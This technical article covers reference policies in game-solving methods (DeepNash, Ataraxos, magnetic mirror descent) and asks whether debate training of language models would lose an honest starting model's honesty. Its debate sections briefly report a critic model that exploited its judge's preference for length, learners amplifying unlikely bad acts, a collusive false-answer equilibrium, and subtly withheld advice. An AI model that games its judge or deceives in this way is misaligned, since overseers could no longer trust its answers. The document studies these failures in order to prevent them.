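# Replacing the reference policy in regularized Nash dynamics, and what becomes of an honest starting reference

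## Zero-sum games, reference policies and honest starting points

Regularized Nash dynamics and magnetic mirror descent are two methods for training programs to play two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. DeepNash, an agent that plays the board game Stratego, learned by regularized Nash dynamics. Both methods penalize the learner for departing from a given way of playing, called the reference policy. The penalty stabilizes learning but leaves the final policy biased toward the reference. Repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest solution removes this bias. Discarding the original reference does no harm in a board game, because it was only a convenient place to start.

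Researchers have proposed training language models by having them argue against each other before a judge, and a developer may choose the starting model because it tends to answer honestly. If training then replaces that model as the reference policy, the honesty could be lost. How much is at risk depends on what the reference was contributing, which takes a little game theory to work out.

### Policies, equilibria and exploitability

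A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is a policy. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer to each question.

Matching pennies is about the simplest zero-sum game. Two players each show one face of a coin, and the first wins a point from the second if the faces match and loses a point if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In this game, both players show heads half the time at equilibrium. If the first player instead shows heads 70% of the time, the second can show tails every time and win an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round. This 0.4 is the exploitability of the first player's policy, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it. Exploitability is zero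 at a Nash equilibrium.

Many papers instead report NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) equates a NashConv of 0.12 with an exploitability of 0.06, the average over two players. Because usage varies, figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two even for the same strategies.

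Finding an equilibrium by learning is harder than recognizing one. If both players keep shifting toward whatever has been working, their strategies can cycle around the equilibrium forever. Perolat and colleagues proved that a broad family of learning rules behaves this way when the equilibrium gives every action positive probability. The penalty is meant to stop this cycling.

### The penalized objective

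The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference μ it is

KL(π, μ) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / μ(a) )

If a reference gives the honest answer to a question 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time, a policy that splits evenly between them has a divergence of about 0.51 from the reference. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so the order matters. The policy's divergence from the reference is infinite if the policy ever takes an action to which the reference gives zero probability.

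The learner maximizes expected payoff minus the penalty:

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − τ · KL(π, μ)

Here Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy, and τ, the regularization strength, sets the price of leaving the reference. The solution takes two lines of algebra. Write Z for the sum of μ(a)·exp(Q(a)/τ) over all actions, and π* for the policy μ(a)·exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z. Gathering everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

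τ · log Z − τ · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is

π(a) ∝ μ(a) · exp( Q(a)/τ )

The learner multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula, with a learned reward in place of Q, to derive a widely used method for training language models on human preferences.

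For two answers, one honest (h) and one dishonest (d), dividing one probability by the other cancels Z:

log( π(h)/π(d) ) = log( μ(h)/μ(d) ) + ( Q(h) − Q(d) )/τ

The left side is the honesty log-odds. It equals the reference's own honesty log-odds plus whatever advantage in payoff honesty has, divided by τ.

In a game, Q depends on the opponent, who is solving the same kind of problem. A regularized equilibrium is a pair of policies that each satisfy the exponential formula against the other. When the reference is uniform, this equilibrium has an older name, quantal response equilibrium. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) extends its results on that case to references that favor some actions over others. Adding each player's penalty to the other's payoff keeps the penalized game zero-sum. *Nash Learning from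 Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest between language-model policies in this way and proves that it has exactly one regularized equilibrium.

The regularized game's equilibrium is generally not the Nash equilibrium of the original game. At a Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses earns the same payoff. If the player uses all the actions, the exponential factors in the formula are equal and cancel, leaving π = μ, so the equilibrium satisfies the formula only if it was already the reference. An equilibrium that omits an action in the reference can't satisfy the formula, because an exponential is never zero and every action in the reference keeps some probability.

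The size of the bias depends on τ. Perolat and colleagues use a lopsided matching pennies game in which the first player wins 1 point for one kind of match, wins 10 for the other, and loses 1 for a mismatch. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose the low-paying face 11 times in 13 (about 85%). With a uniform reference and τ = 1, solving the formula for both players gives 68% and 90%. With τ = 10 it gives 43% and 63%, and NashConv is about 3.2 in a game whose payoffs run only from −1 to 10. Lowering τ shrinks the bias but also weakens the steadying effect, and Perolat and colleagues warn that their algorithm may diverge at low values.

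### Debate as an oversight game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for supervising models whose answers a human cannot check directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same, so neither agent has to defend a lie. The agents then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

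Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations unaided, but can follow the one line of argument that the debaters chose to dispute.

The argument for debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, there is hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a proposed answer, and problems in PSPACE, a class generally believed to be far larger, by watching an optimally played debate.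 They also ran a small experiment in which a classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The experimenters assigned the roles, and the players searched for moves instead of learning them, so the result is evidence about whether honesty is the stronger strategy in that game, not about whether training would find it.

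That is a separate question, and experimenters are now studying it in large language models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions before a weaker, frozen judge. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so the payoffs sum to one instead of zero, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

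Methods from board games are attractive for debate for two reasons. First, the argument for honesty depends on equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, and requires such equilibria to contain mistakes in only a small share of cases. A guarantee about equilibria of the original debate may not hold if a heavy penalty toward a reference changes the game. Second, debate may cycle, as matching pennies does. Irving and colleagues imagined both agents learning to be honest, then forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. A moving reference offers both stable learning and an unbiased result.

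### What an honest reference is for

An honest reference is a starting reference policy that a developer chooses because it mostly gives honest answers. Usually the same model is both the reference and the starting point for training, as in the work of Rafailov and colleagues and of Munos and colleagues. This makes it easy to confuse three roles that can be separated.

One use of an honest reference policy is as the starting point for training. This requires no penalty, since the model starts honest even with τ at zero. The lasting benefit is less obvious. If the reference and τ stay fixed and training converges, the starting policy does not affect the result, because there is only one regularized equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues' convergence theorem holds for any starting policy that gives every action some probability. But real training runs stop well before convergence, so the starting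 policy can still matter a good deal.

The reference policy is also meant to hold the trained policy back when the judge errs. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's outputs grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists judge exploitation as an open challenge.

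The log-odds formula shows that the penalty protects honesty only when τ is not small compared with the judge's error. Suppose the reference is honest 95% of the time, odds of 19 to 1, and a flaw in the judge raises the dishonest answer's chance of winning to 10 percentage points above the honest answer's. With τ = 0.1 and the opponent's play held constant, the odds fall to about 7 to 1, so the policy is still honest 87% of the time. With τ = 0.02, it is honest only 11% of the time.

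Experiments on ordinary preference training fit this picture. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with a standard learned reward model, which may overrate unfamiliar answers, the policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than the one trained without it. With a reward model built to avoid such overrating, the policy trained without the penalty did better, so the penalty had helped only by limiting the effect of the reward model's errors.

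A KL penalty toward an honest reference gives limited protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that such a penalty does not fix reward errors with heavy tails, where a few answers get enormously inflated scores. Debate largely avoids that problem because a verdict can be wrong by no more than a whole win. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues raise a concern that is harder to dismiss in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They agree that a penalty toward a trusted policy keeps very bad outcomes unlikely if they are unlikely under that policy. But the reference is usually a model that imitates the trusted policy. In a new kind of situation, a cautious imitator gives some probability to acts that the people it imitates would never commit, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. A learner can amplify that probability with little increase in KL divergence. When Cohen and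 colleagues fine-tuned a language model against such a reference, it exploited this weakness, with results they describe as bad though not catastrophic. Oversight games are meant for questions that people can't check, where we can't confirm that the reference is honest.

The reference's remaining function is to break ties. When the judge rates two answers equally, Q(h) equals Q(d), and the formula gives the policy exactly the reference's honesty log-odds for any τ above zero. Holding the policy back, by contrast, requires a τ comparable to the judge's error.

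Equilibria with equal payoffs can differ in whether the players' answers are true. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) have one player receive an instruction to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and a second player guess from the answer which instruction it was. Both score when the guess is right. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the pair can agree that "Nairobi" signals correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, and they will score perfectly. That is a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs as the truthful one. Jacob and colleagues discourage it with a KL penalty toward the language model's initial policies, which already favor true answers. Their game is not zero-sum, because the players share a payoff, but payoffs also fail to favor the true answer in a debate when the judge cannot tell it from a false one.

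*Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a less visible version in which a model gives research advice that is sound in every part but systematically leaves out what its users have overlooked. It proposes using a further game to force variety among equally good answers. A commenter preferred a KL penalty toward an imitation of how a human would have continued the work, which is in effect an honest reference for the choices the reward leaves open. One of the proposal's authors objected that this could limit a model to human ability.

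A fixed reference can do all of this, but it biases the equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues remove the bias by solving the penalized game, making its solution the new reference, and repeating. Each period with a given reference is a stage. Once a new solution coincides with its reference, the penalty is zero and exerts no pull. By then, the honest model that supplied the starting behavior has not been the reference for many stages. The penalty now holds the learner close to a policy that earlier stages may already have bent toward the judge's mistakes, and ties are broken in favor of honesty only if that leaning has carried over from each reference to the next. The convergence proofs don't address what happens to each job as the reference changes, because they were written for games in which nobody cared about the starting policy.

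## Regularized Nash dynamics and DeepNash

A short calculation on matching pennies shows why two programs that train against each other end up cycling. Adding one term to the calculation shows why penalizing distance from a reference policy stops the cycling.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Perolat and colleagues study a learning rule called follow the regularized leader. Each player keeps a running total y(a) of what each action a would have earned so far against the opponent's changing policy, and then plays the policy π that maximizes

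Σₐ π(a) · y(a) − φ(π)

Here φ is a fixed function that keeps the player from putting all probability on the action with the highest current total. If φ is the negative entropy, Σₐ π(a)·log π(a), each action's probability is proportional to exp(y(a)). Despite the word "regularized" in its name, the rule has no reference policy. φ only determines how the totals become probabilities and doesn't pull the totals back toward any particular values.

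In continuous time, and with this choice of φ, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [ Q(a) − Σ_b π(b)·Q(b) ]

An action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it is doing than the player's average. Now take matching pennies, with p for the first player's probability of heads and q for the second's. The first player, who wants the coins to match, earns 4q − 2 more from heads than from tails. The second earns 4p − 2 less. The dynamics are therefore

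dp/dt = p(1−p)(4q−2)
dq/dt = −q(1−q)(4p−2)

Under these two equations, the product p(1−p)·q(1−q) has a time derivative of zero, so it keeps its starting value. The product is 0.0625 at the Nash equilibrium, where p and q are both one half, and smaller everywhere else. If the first player starts at 70% heads and the second at 50%, the product stays at 0.0525, so the pair can't reach equilibrium or get steadily closer to it.

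The players' policies cycle. The second player responds to the excess of heads by drifting toward tails, and reaches 30% heads just as the first player, who has been losing, falls back to 50%. The first player continues down to 30%, by which time the second has returned to 50% and is moving toward 70%. The same pattern then repeats with heads and tails swapped. Twice in each cycle, the first player's policy is as exploitable as it was at the start.

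Both players show heads exactly half the time on average over a full lap, so the average policy is an equilibrium even though the current policy almost never is. Many older game-solving algorithms rely on this and output the average policy. Perolat and colleagues point out that this approach works badly with neural networks, because there is no good way to average a large network's policies over its training history. They also note that the current policy can move away from the equilibrium instead of circling it.

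Their theorem shows that the circling in simple games like this one also occurs in games with many moves and hidden information. They prove that the dynamics, written in suitable coordinates, preserve volume, as the flow of an incompressible fluid does, and that every trajectory stays within a bounded region. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every trajectory repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, so it can't converge to anything else. Their theorem holds only if payoffs depend solely on the actions taken, an assumption that Perolat and colleagues deliberately broke.

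### Three steps in a loop

The method starts by making each player's payoff depend on the policies as well as on the actions. If player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b, player 1 now receives

r(a, b) − τ · log( π₁(a)/μ₁(a) ) + τ · log( π₂(b)/μ₂(b) )

where r is the original payoff and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two players' reference policies. Player 2 receives the negative of this. An action that a player uses more often than the reference does now costs something, and an action that the player neglects earns a bonus. Suppose the reference is an even split and the player shows heads 90% of the time. Each heads costs 0.59τ, and each tails earns 1.61τ. The average cost comes to 0.37τ, which is τ times the KL divergence between the two policies. The reward transformation, as Perolat and colleagues call it, is the KL penalty delivered one action at a time.

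The players then run the replicator dynamics on the transformed payoffs until they settle. To see why they do settle, it helps to track the log-odds of heads, L = log(p/(1−p)), instead of p. In the original game, the first player's L changes at the rate 4q − 2. In the transformed game the rate is

dL/dt = (4q − 2) − τ · (L − L_ref)

where L_ref is the log-odds of heads under the reference. The added term works like friction or, more exactly, like a spring, since it grows with the distance from the reference. When L stops changing, L equals L_ref plus (4q − 2)/τ, which is the log-odds formula for a regularized equilibrium. The fixed point of the dynamics and the regularized equilibrium are the same thing.

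The strength τ determines how quickly the circling dies out. With an even reference, and close to the equilibrium, the players spiral inward, and their distance from the center shrinks by a factor of exp(−2πτ) on every lap. At τ = 0.2, each lap leaves about 28% of the distance. At τ = 0.01, it leaves 94%, so the players need dozens of laps to get close to the center. For the general case, Perolat and colleagues construct a measure of the distance between the current policies and the regularized equilibrium. They prove that in simple one-move games this measure falls at least as fast as τ times the remaining KL divergences. When τ is zero, the bound no longer guarantees any decline, and in matching pennies the measure stays constant because it is another form of the conserved product.

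The penalty still biases this fixed point, so the last step of the loop makes it the new reference, and the players run the dynamics again. Perolat and colleagues start from the uniform policy and prove that each new fixed point is closer to the Nash equilibrium of the original game than the one before. A later section covers the proof.

### Matching pennies, stage by stage

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepNash, illustrates the loop with matching pennies. Both players start with a reference policy that plays heads with probability 0.999, which is nearly as far from equilibrium as a policy that gives both actions some probability can be. With a regularization strength of 0.2, the paper gives the first stage's fixed point as heads with probability 0.896 for one player and 0.263 for the other.

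These figures fit the ordinary payoffs of plus or minus one. The reference's log-odds of heads are log 999, or 6.91. If the second player shows heads 26.3% of the time, heads is worse than tails for the first player by 0.948. Dividing this by 0.2 gives 4.74, which lowers the log-odds to 2.17, a probability of about 0.897. If the first player shows heads 89.6% of the time, heads is worse for the second player by 1.584. Dividing by 0.2 gives 7.92, which lowers the log-odds to −1.01, a probability of about 0.27. Solving the two equations together gives 0.897 and 0.263, within a thousandth of the published values.

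Repeating the calculation with each solution as the next reference gives the following sequence. The last column is the average exploitability of the two players' policies.

| Reference after | First player, heads | Second player, heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Stage 1 | 0.897 | 0.263 | 0.634 |
| Stage 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.142 |
| Stage 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.024 |
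| Stage 4 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

The individual probabilities approach one half unevenly. The second player's drops from 0.999 to 0.263 in a single stage, overshooting one half, and the first player's hardly changes between the second and third stages. But the exploitability falls at every stage, and after four stages the absurd starting point has almost no remaining effect.

A fixed reference could reach the same accuracy if τ were small enough. With the reference left at 0.999, an exploitability of 0.005 requires τ to be about 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the 0.2 used above. With τ that small, the spiral loses only about 1% of its width per lap. Replacing the reference lets the learner reach an accurate answer while keeping the penalty strong, so it still settles quickly.

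### From two coins to forty pieces

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em, and a game often takes hundreds of moves. No computer can calculate the exact payoff of each action in such a game, or run the replicator dynamics to their fixed point. DeepNash approximates both with a neural network that plays against itself.

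The network takes a position as input and outputs a policy and an estimate of the position's value. DeepNash trains the value estimate with a version of v-trace, a method for learning from games played by a slightly older copy of the network. V-trace weights each recorded move by how much more or less likely the current network would be to make it, and caps the weights so that a few unusual moves can't dominate. The estimate uses the transformed payoffs, so the value of an early move includes penalties that come later. Training therefore discourages moves that lead to positions where playing well would require departing from the reference policy.

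DeepNash updates its policy with neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD. A network normally expresses its policy through scores called logits, which it exponentiates and scales to get probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes an action's logit by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than average, multiplied by the action's current probability, so an action with a probability of one in a thousand has its advantage scaled down a thousandfold. NeuRD changes the logit by the advantage alone, as the replicator dynamics do. This helps when opponents keep changing, because an ordinary policy gradient would take a very long time to bring back a bluff that was useless against an earlier opponent but is excellent against the current one. Without the probability factor, logits can grow too large, so DeepNash stops pushing a logit once it has passed a set bound.

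DeepNash replaces the reference gradually, because replacing it all at once would abruptly change the payoffs and make the value estimates wrong. Over the first half of each stage, it shifts weight from a penalty for departing from the previous reference to a penalty for departing from the new one.

DeepNash keeps τ at 0.2 and ends each stage after a set number of training steps, whether or not the policy has converged. Stages lasted 10,000 steps at first and 100,000 later. The full run of 7.21 million steps replaced the reference policy roughly 160 times, with about a hundred of those replacements in the first million steps. The game is too large for anyone to have checked whether the network was near the regularized equilibrium when a stage ended. The theory describes exact fixed points, so it gives a reason to expect good behavior from DeepNash but no guarantee.

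DeepNash's first reference policy was an untrained network. DeepMind (2022), which built DeepNash, describes it as learning the game from scratch by playing against itself. It had no human games to imitate, and its initial policy moved pieces more or less at random, so it was best for training to leave that policy behind quickly. Perolat and colleagues' uniform starting policy was not worth preserving either, and the 0.999 in the matching pennies example shows that a bad start does no lasting damage. The loop would leave behind a language model chosen for its honesty in the same way.

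### How well DeepNash played

In April 2022, DeepNash played on Gravon, an online platform for Stratego, and won 42 of 50 ranked games, or 84%. DeepMind reported that this put it among the top three players in the site's history. DeepNash also won more than 97% of its games against other Stratego programs.

Those 50 games were a weaker test than they looked. By 2022 most strong players had left Gravon, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a program, or that it used a fixed policy whose weaknesses they could have exploited again in the next game. This matters for judging the method, because a policy close to a Nash equilibrium should hold up against an opponent who studies it. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash played people who knew what they were facing. It won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the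 highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

The DeepNash paper also describes a more mundane weakness. The trained network kept giving small probabilities to plainly bad moves. If a move that throws away an important piece comes up once in a thousand turns, there is a 26% chance of making it at least once in 300 turns. Some of this is unavoidable because the exponential formula never reduces a probability to zero. DeepNash's developers removed these blunders by thresholding. They set the probability of any action below a cutoff to zero and redistributed that probability among the remaining actions. The cutoff belongs outside the training loop, because a reference policy that gave an action zero probability would rule it out in every later stage, however useful it became.

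### Ataraxos and the return of the fixed reference

DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, an agent that won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses in its play. He was also among the players who beat DeepNash in 2023.

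Ataraxos does not use regularized Nash dynamics. The revised version of the paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describes a penalty that pulls the policy toward a fixed reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The penalty's weight in training iteration t is 0.05/t^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to roughly 0.002 over a run of about 42,000 iterations. A separate network arranges the pieces before the game, and its bonus for unpredictability shrinks on a similar schedule.

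In matching pennies, a weak penalty toward a fixed reference hardly damped the cycling. Ataraxos makes this approach work by shrinking the learning steps along with the penalty. Smaller steps need less damping to keep the learner from overshooting and the cycles from growing. The learning rate for moves stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 iterations and then falls to a twentieth of that by around iteration 35,000. A second KL penalty, with a constant weight of 0.1, limits how far each update can move from the policy that generated the latest batch of games. It slows movement without pulling the policy back toward a fixed reference. The idea of matching step size to regularization comes from magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota had developed with another group of colleagues in 2022.

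Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to a reserve of energy that training uses up. When they reduced the penalty too cautiously, the agent's play remained underdeveloped. When they reduced it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but its choices became predictable. It then learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy for moves | Latest solution, replaced about 160 times | Random legal moves, never replaced |
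| Regularization strength | 0.2 | 0.05, falling to about 0.002 |
| Where the penalty acts | In the payoffs, so later penalties affect earlier moves | On each move separately |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The gap in results is limited evidence about moving and fixed references, because Ataraxos also has a different kind of network, a much faster simulator, and search during play. It trains only on moves whose estimated advantage is large, which cut the time per iteration by a factor of about 2.5 and made the agent stronger. Sokota and colleagues found that removing the gradual weakening of the penalty made a material difference, but they did not test a moving reference in its place. They also could not play the two programs against each other, because DeepMind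 told them that DeepNash's code no longer runs. Ataraxos does show that a program can play Stratego at a superhuman level without replacing the reference.

Search doesn't fully explain its success either. Sokota and colleagues trained another version for Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, and first tested it without search. It won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked human players, though it beat Niemeijer only narrowly, 26 wins to 21. That version's penalty weight stopped falling at 0.006, so a slight bias toward random moves remained throughout.

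Even simpler training has worked in other games with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, rewarding it only for winning. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. This result is compatible with the argument from cycling, because the theorem concerns convergence to an equilibrium, and an agent can be far from equilibrium and still beat every person who plays it. It may also matter that the agent played best with a running average of the network's parameters, which Ataraxos also uses, instead of the latest ones. Averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging policies, but it could plausibly smooth out a cycle in much the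 same way.

The search that Ataraxos performs before each move offers a cleaner look at what a reference contributes. The program guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move many times, and obtains an estimated value q(a) for each. It does not simply take the move with the highest estimate. It samples from the policy π that maximizes

Σₐ π(a) · q(a) − 0.002 · KL(π, ρ) − 0.02 · KL(π, π_net)

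where ρ is the random-move policy and π_net is the policy of the trained network. Two penalties of this kind combine into one. The solution is the same as with a single penalty of strength 0.022 toward a blend of the two references, a geometric average in which the network counts ten times as heavily as random play.

Sokota and colleagues removed each penalty in turn and measured the agent's Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players. With both penalties, the search was rated 2,218, compared with 2,095 for the network without search. Removing the penalty toward random moves lowered the rating to 2,174, a difference small enough to be chance. Removing the penalty toward the network lowered it to 1,733, far below the network without search. The estimates q(a) come from the network playing both sides, and Sokota and colleagues conclude that an unrestrained search adapts to quirks of that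 network that other opponents don't share. The penalty toward the network, which already played well, kept the search from acting on errors in its own estimates.

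## Magnetic mirror descent and the trailing magnet

The rule that Ataraxos applies in its search has the same form as one update of magnetic mirror descent, the learning method that Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues published in 2022. In that method, both players apply the rule over and over during training. Each update takes a player from its current policy π_t to the policy π that maximizes

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − τ · KL(π, μ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

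The policy μ is the magnet, which is this method's name for the reference policy. The number η is the step size. A large η makes it cheap to move far in one update. (Papers on regularized Nash dynamics use the letter η for the regularization strength, which is τ here.)

The penalty toward the magnet changes where learning ends, while the penalty toward the current policy only slows learning, because it is zero once the player's policy stops changing. Some slowing is necessary, since the payoffs Q(a) are correct only against the opponent's current policy, which is also changing.

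The solution has a closed form:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) · μ(a)^(τη) · exp( η·Q(a) ) ]^( 1/(1+τη) )

It is easier to read in log-odds. With two actions, let L be the log-odds of the first under the current policy, L_μ its log-odds under the magnet, and ΔQ its advantage in payoff. The update is then

L_new = (1 − w) · L + w · ( L_μ + ΔQ/τ ), where w = τη/(1+τη)

The second bracket is the log-odds formula for the best penalized reply to the opponent's current policy. Each update moves the player a fraction w of the way to that reply. When τ and η are both 0.2, w is just under 4%.

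### What a fixed magnet guarantees

Let D be the KL divergence of the regularized equilibrium from the current policies, summed over the two players. Sokota and colleagues proved that if the magnet stays fixed and η is at most τ/M², where M is the largest payoff in absolute value, every update divides D by at least 1 + ητ. The current policies therefore converge exponentially fast, without averaging over past policies. But they converge to the regularized equilibrium, which is biased toward the magnet.

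The proof relies on the fact that the payoffs in a zero-sum game can't jointly push the two players away from the equilibrium. The magnet pulls them toward it with a strength proportional to ητ. Each update also introduces an error, because each player responds to the policy its opponent held before the update. This error grows with the square of η, so the pull outweighs it when the step size η is small enough.

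In matching pennies with an even magnet, the theorem's bound is exact close to the equilibrium. With τ and η both at 0.2, each update there divides D by 1.04, which matches the bound. If η exceeds about 0.42 at the same τ, the error dominates and the players spiral outward. Without a magnet, the replicator dynamics circle endlessly in continuous time, but discrete updates spiral outward at any step size. At a step size of 0.1, each lap is about 37% wider than the one before.

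The theorem also shows why reducing the bias with a very small τ takes many updates. In matching pennies, cutting D by a factor of 50 takes about 100 updates at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.01, the largest permitted step is also 0.01, and the same reduction takes about 39,000 updates. Halving τ roughly quadruples the number of updates. Sokota and colleagues found that steps larger than the theorem permits sped up convergence in one-move games taken from the board game Diplomacy.

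In games with many moves, the theorem applies to policies in sequence form, which records, for each action, the product of the player's own probabilities along the way to it. Reinforcement learning normally works decision by decision, using an estimated value for each action. Sokota and colleagues had no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges when run this way, though it did in all four small games they tried. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) supplied part of the missing theory in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proving that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularized equilibrium in sequential games with hidden information. Their guarantee is for the best iterate, which means that some policy produced during training comes close, though the last one may not. It also concerns the regularized equilibrium, so it does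 not remove the bias that regularization introduces.

### Shrinking the strength or moving the magnet

Sokota and colleagues tried two ways of getting from the regularized equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium. One keeps the magnet fixed and shrinks the regularization strength τ during training. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they set both τ and the step size η to 1/√t at update t, so each had fallen to 0.01 after 10,000 updates. Ataraxos later lowered both together as well.

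The other way holds τ and η constant and lets the magnet trail behind the policy:

μ_{t+1}(a) ∝ μ_t(a)^0.95 · π_{t+1}(a)^0.05

This is a geometric average, which amounts to an ordinary average of log-odds. After every update, the magnet's log-odds move 5% of the way toward the policy's. Sokota and colleagues combined this trailing rate of 0.05 with a penalty strength of 1 and a step size of 0.1. With these settings, each update moves the policy about 9% of the way toward its best penalized reply.

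If the magnet and the policy stop changing, they coincide and the penalty vanishes. By the update formula, ΔQ must then be zero, so if every action still has some probability, the policy is an exact Nash equilibrium of the original game. In matching pennies, the magnet and policy do converge. The update formula implies that, near the equilibrium and with these settings, their distance from it halves about every 47 updates, whatever the starting magnet was. Shrinking τ as 1/√t gives much slower convergence if the magnet is lopsided. The remaining bias is proportional to τ, so halving it requires quadrupling the total number of updates.

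Matching pennies is an easy case because it has only two actions and the equilibrium uses both. For harder games, the natural comparison is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for games small enough to store every decision in a table. At each decision, CFR keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done and favors actions with positive totals. Its average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, but its current policy may not. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero.

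Sokota and colleagues compared both of their methods with CFR and CFR+ on four games. Abrupt Dark Hex is a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones and lose a turn if they try an occupied cell. Leduc poker uses a deck of six cards.

| Game | Positions before the end | Shrinking strength: τ and η at update t | Trailing magnet: τ, η and trailing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 1/√t and 1/√t | 1, 0.1 and 0.05 |
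| 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 471 | 1/√t and 1/√t | 1, 0.1 and 0.05 |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 8,176 | 1/√t and 2/√t | 1, 0.1 and 0.05 |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | 5/√t and 1/√t | 1, 0.1 and 0.05 |

CFR+ performed best overall. Both versions of magnetic mirror descent matched or beat plain CFR, and in both, the current policy itself approached equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues noted that the trailing magnet could converge much faster than shrinking the regularization strength. The trailing magnet also used the same settings in every game, whereas the shrinking schedules varied by game.

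That is encouraging, but it is one experiment on tiny games in which the players received the exact value of every action at every decision. When players had to learn from sampled games, a sampling version of CFR generally did better than magnetic mirror descent with shrinking strength and the simplest value estimates. The paper does not test the trailing magnet on sampled games.

The paper's deep-learning experiments did not use the trailing magnet either. Sokota and colleagues trained neural networks on 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks. They shrank the strength τ during training, from about 0.16 after a million steps of play to 0.05 after ten million. They then trained a new opponent to exploit each finished agent, and scored the agent on a scale where 1 means that the opponent always wins. The agents scored 0.20 in Dark Hex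 and 0.15 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, scored 1.00 and 0.90, which is worse than choosing moves at random.

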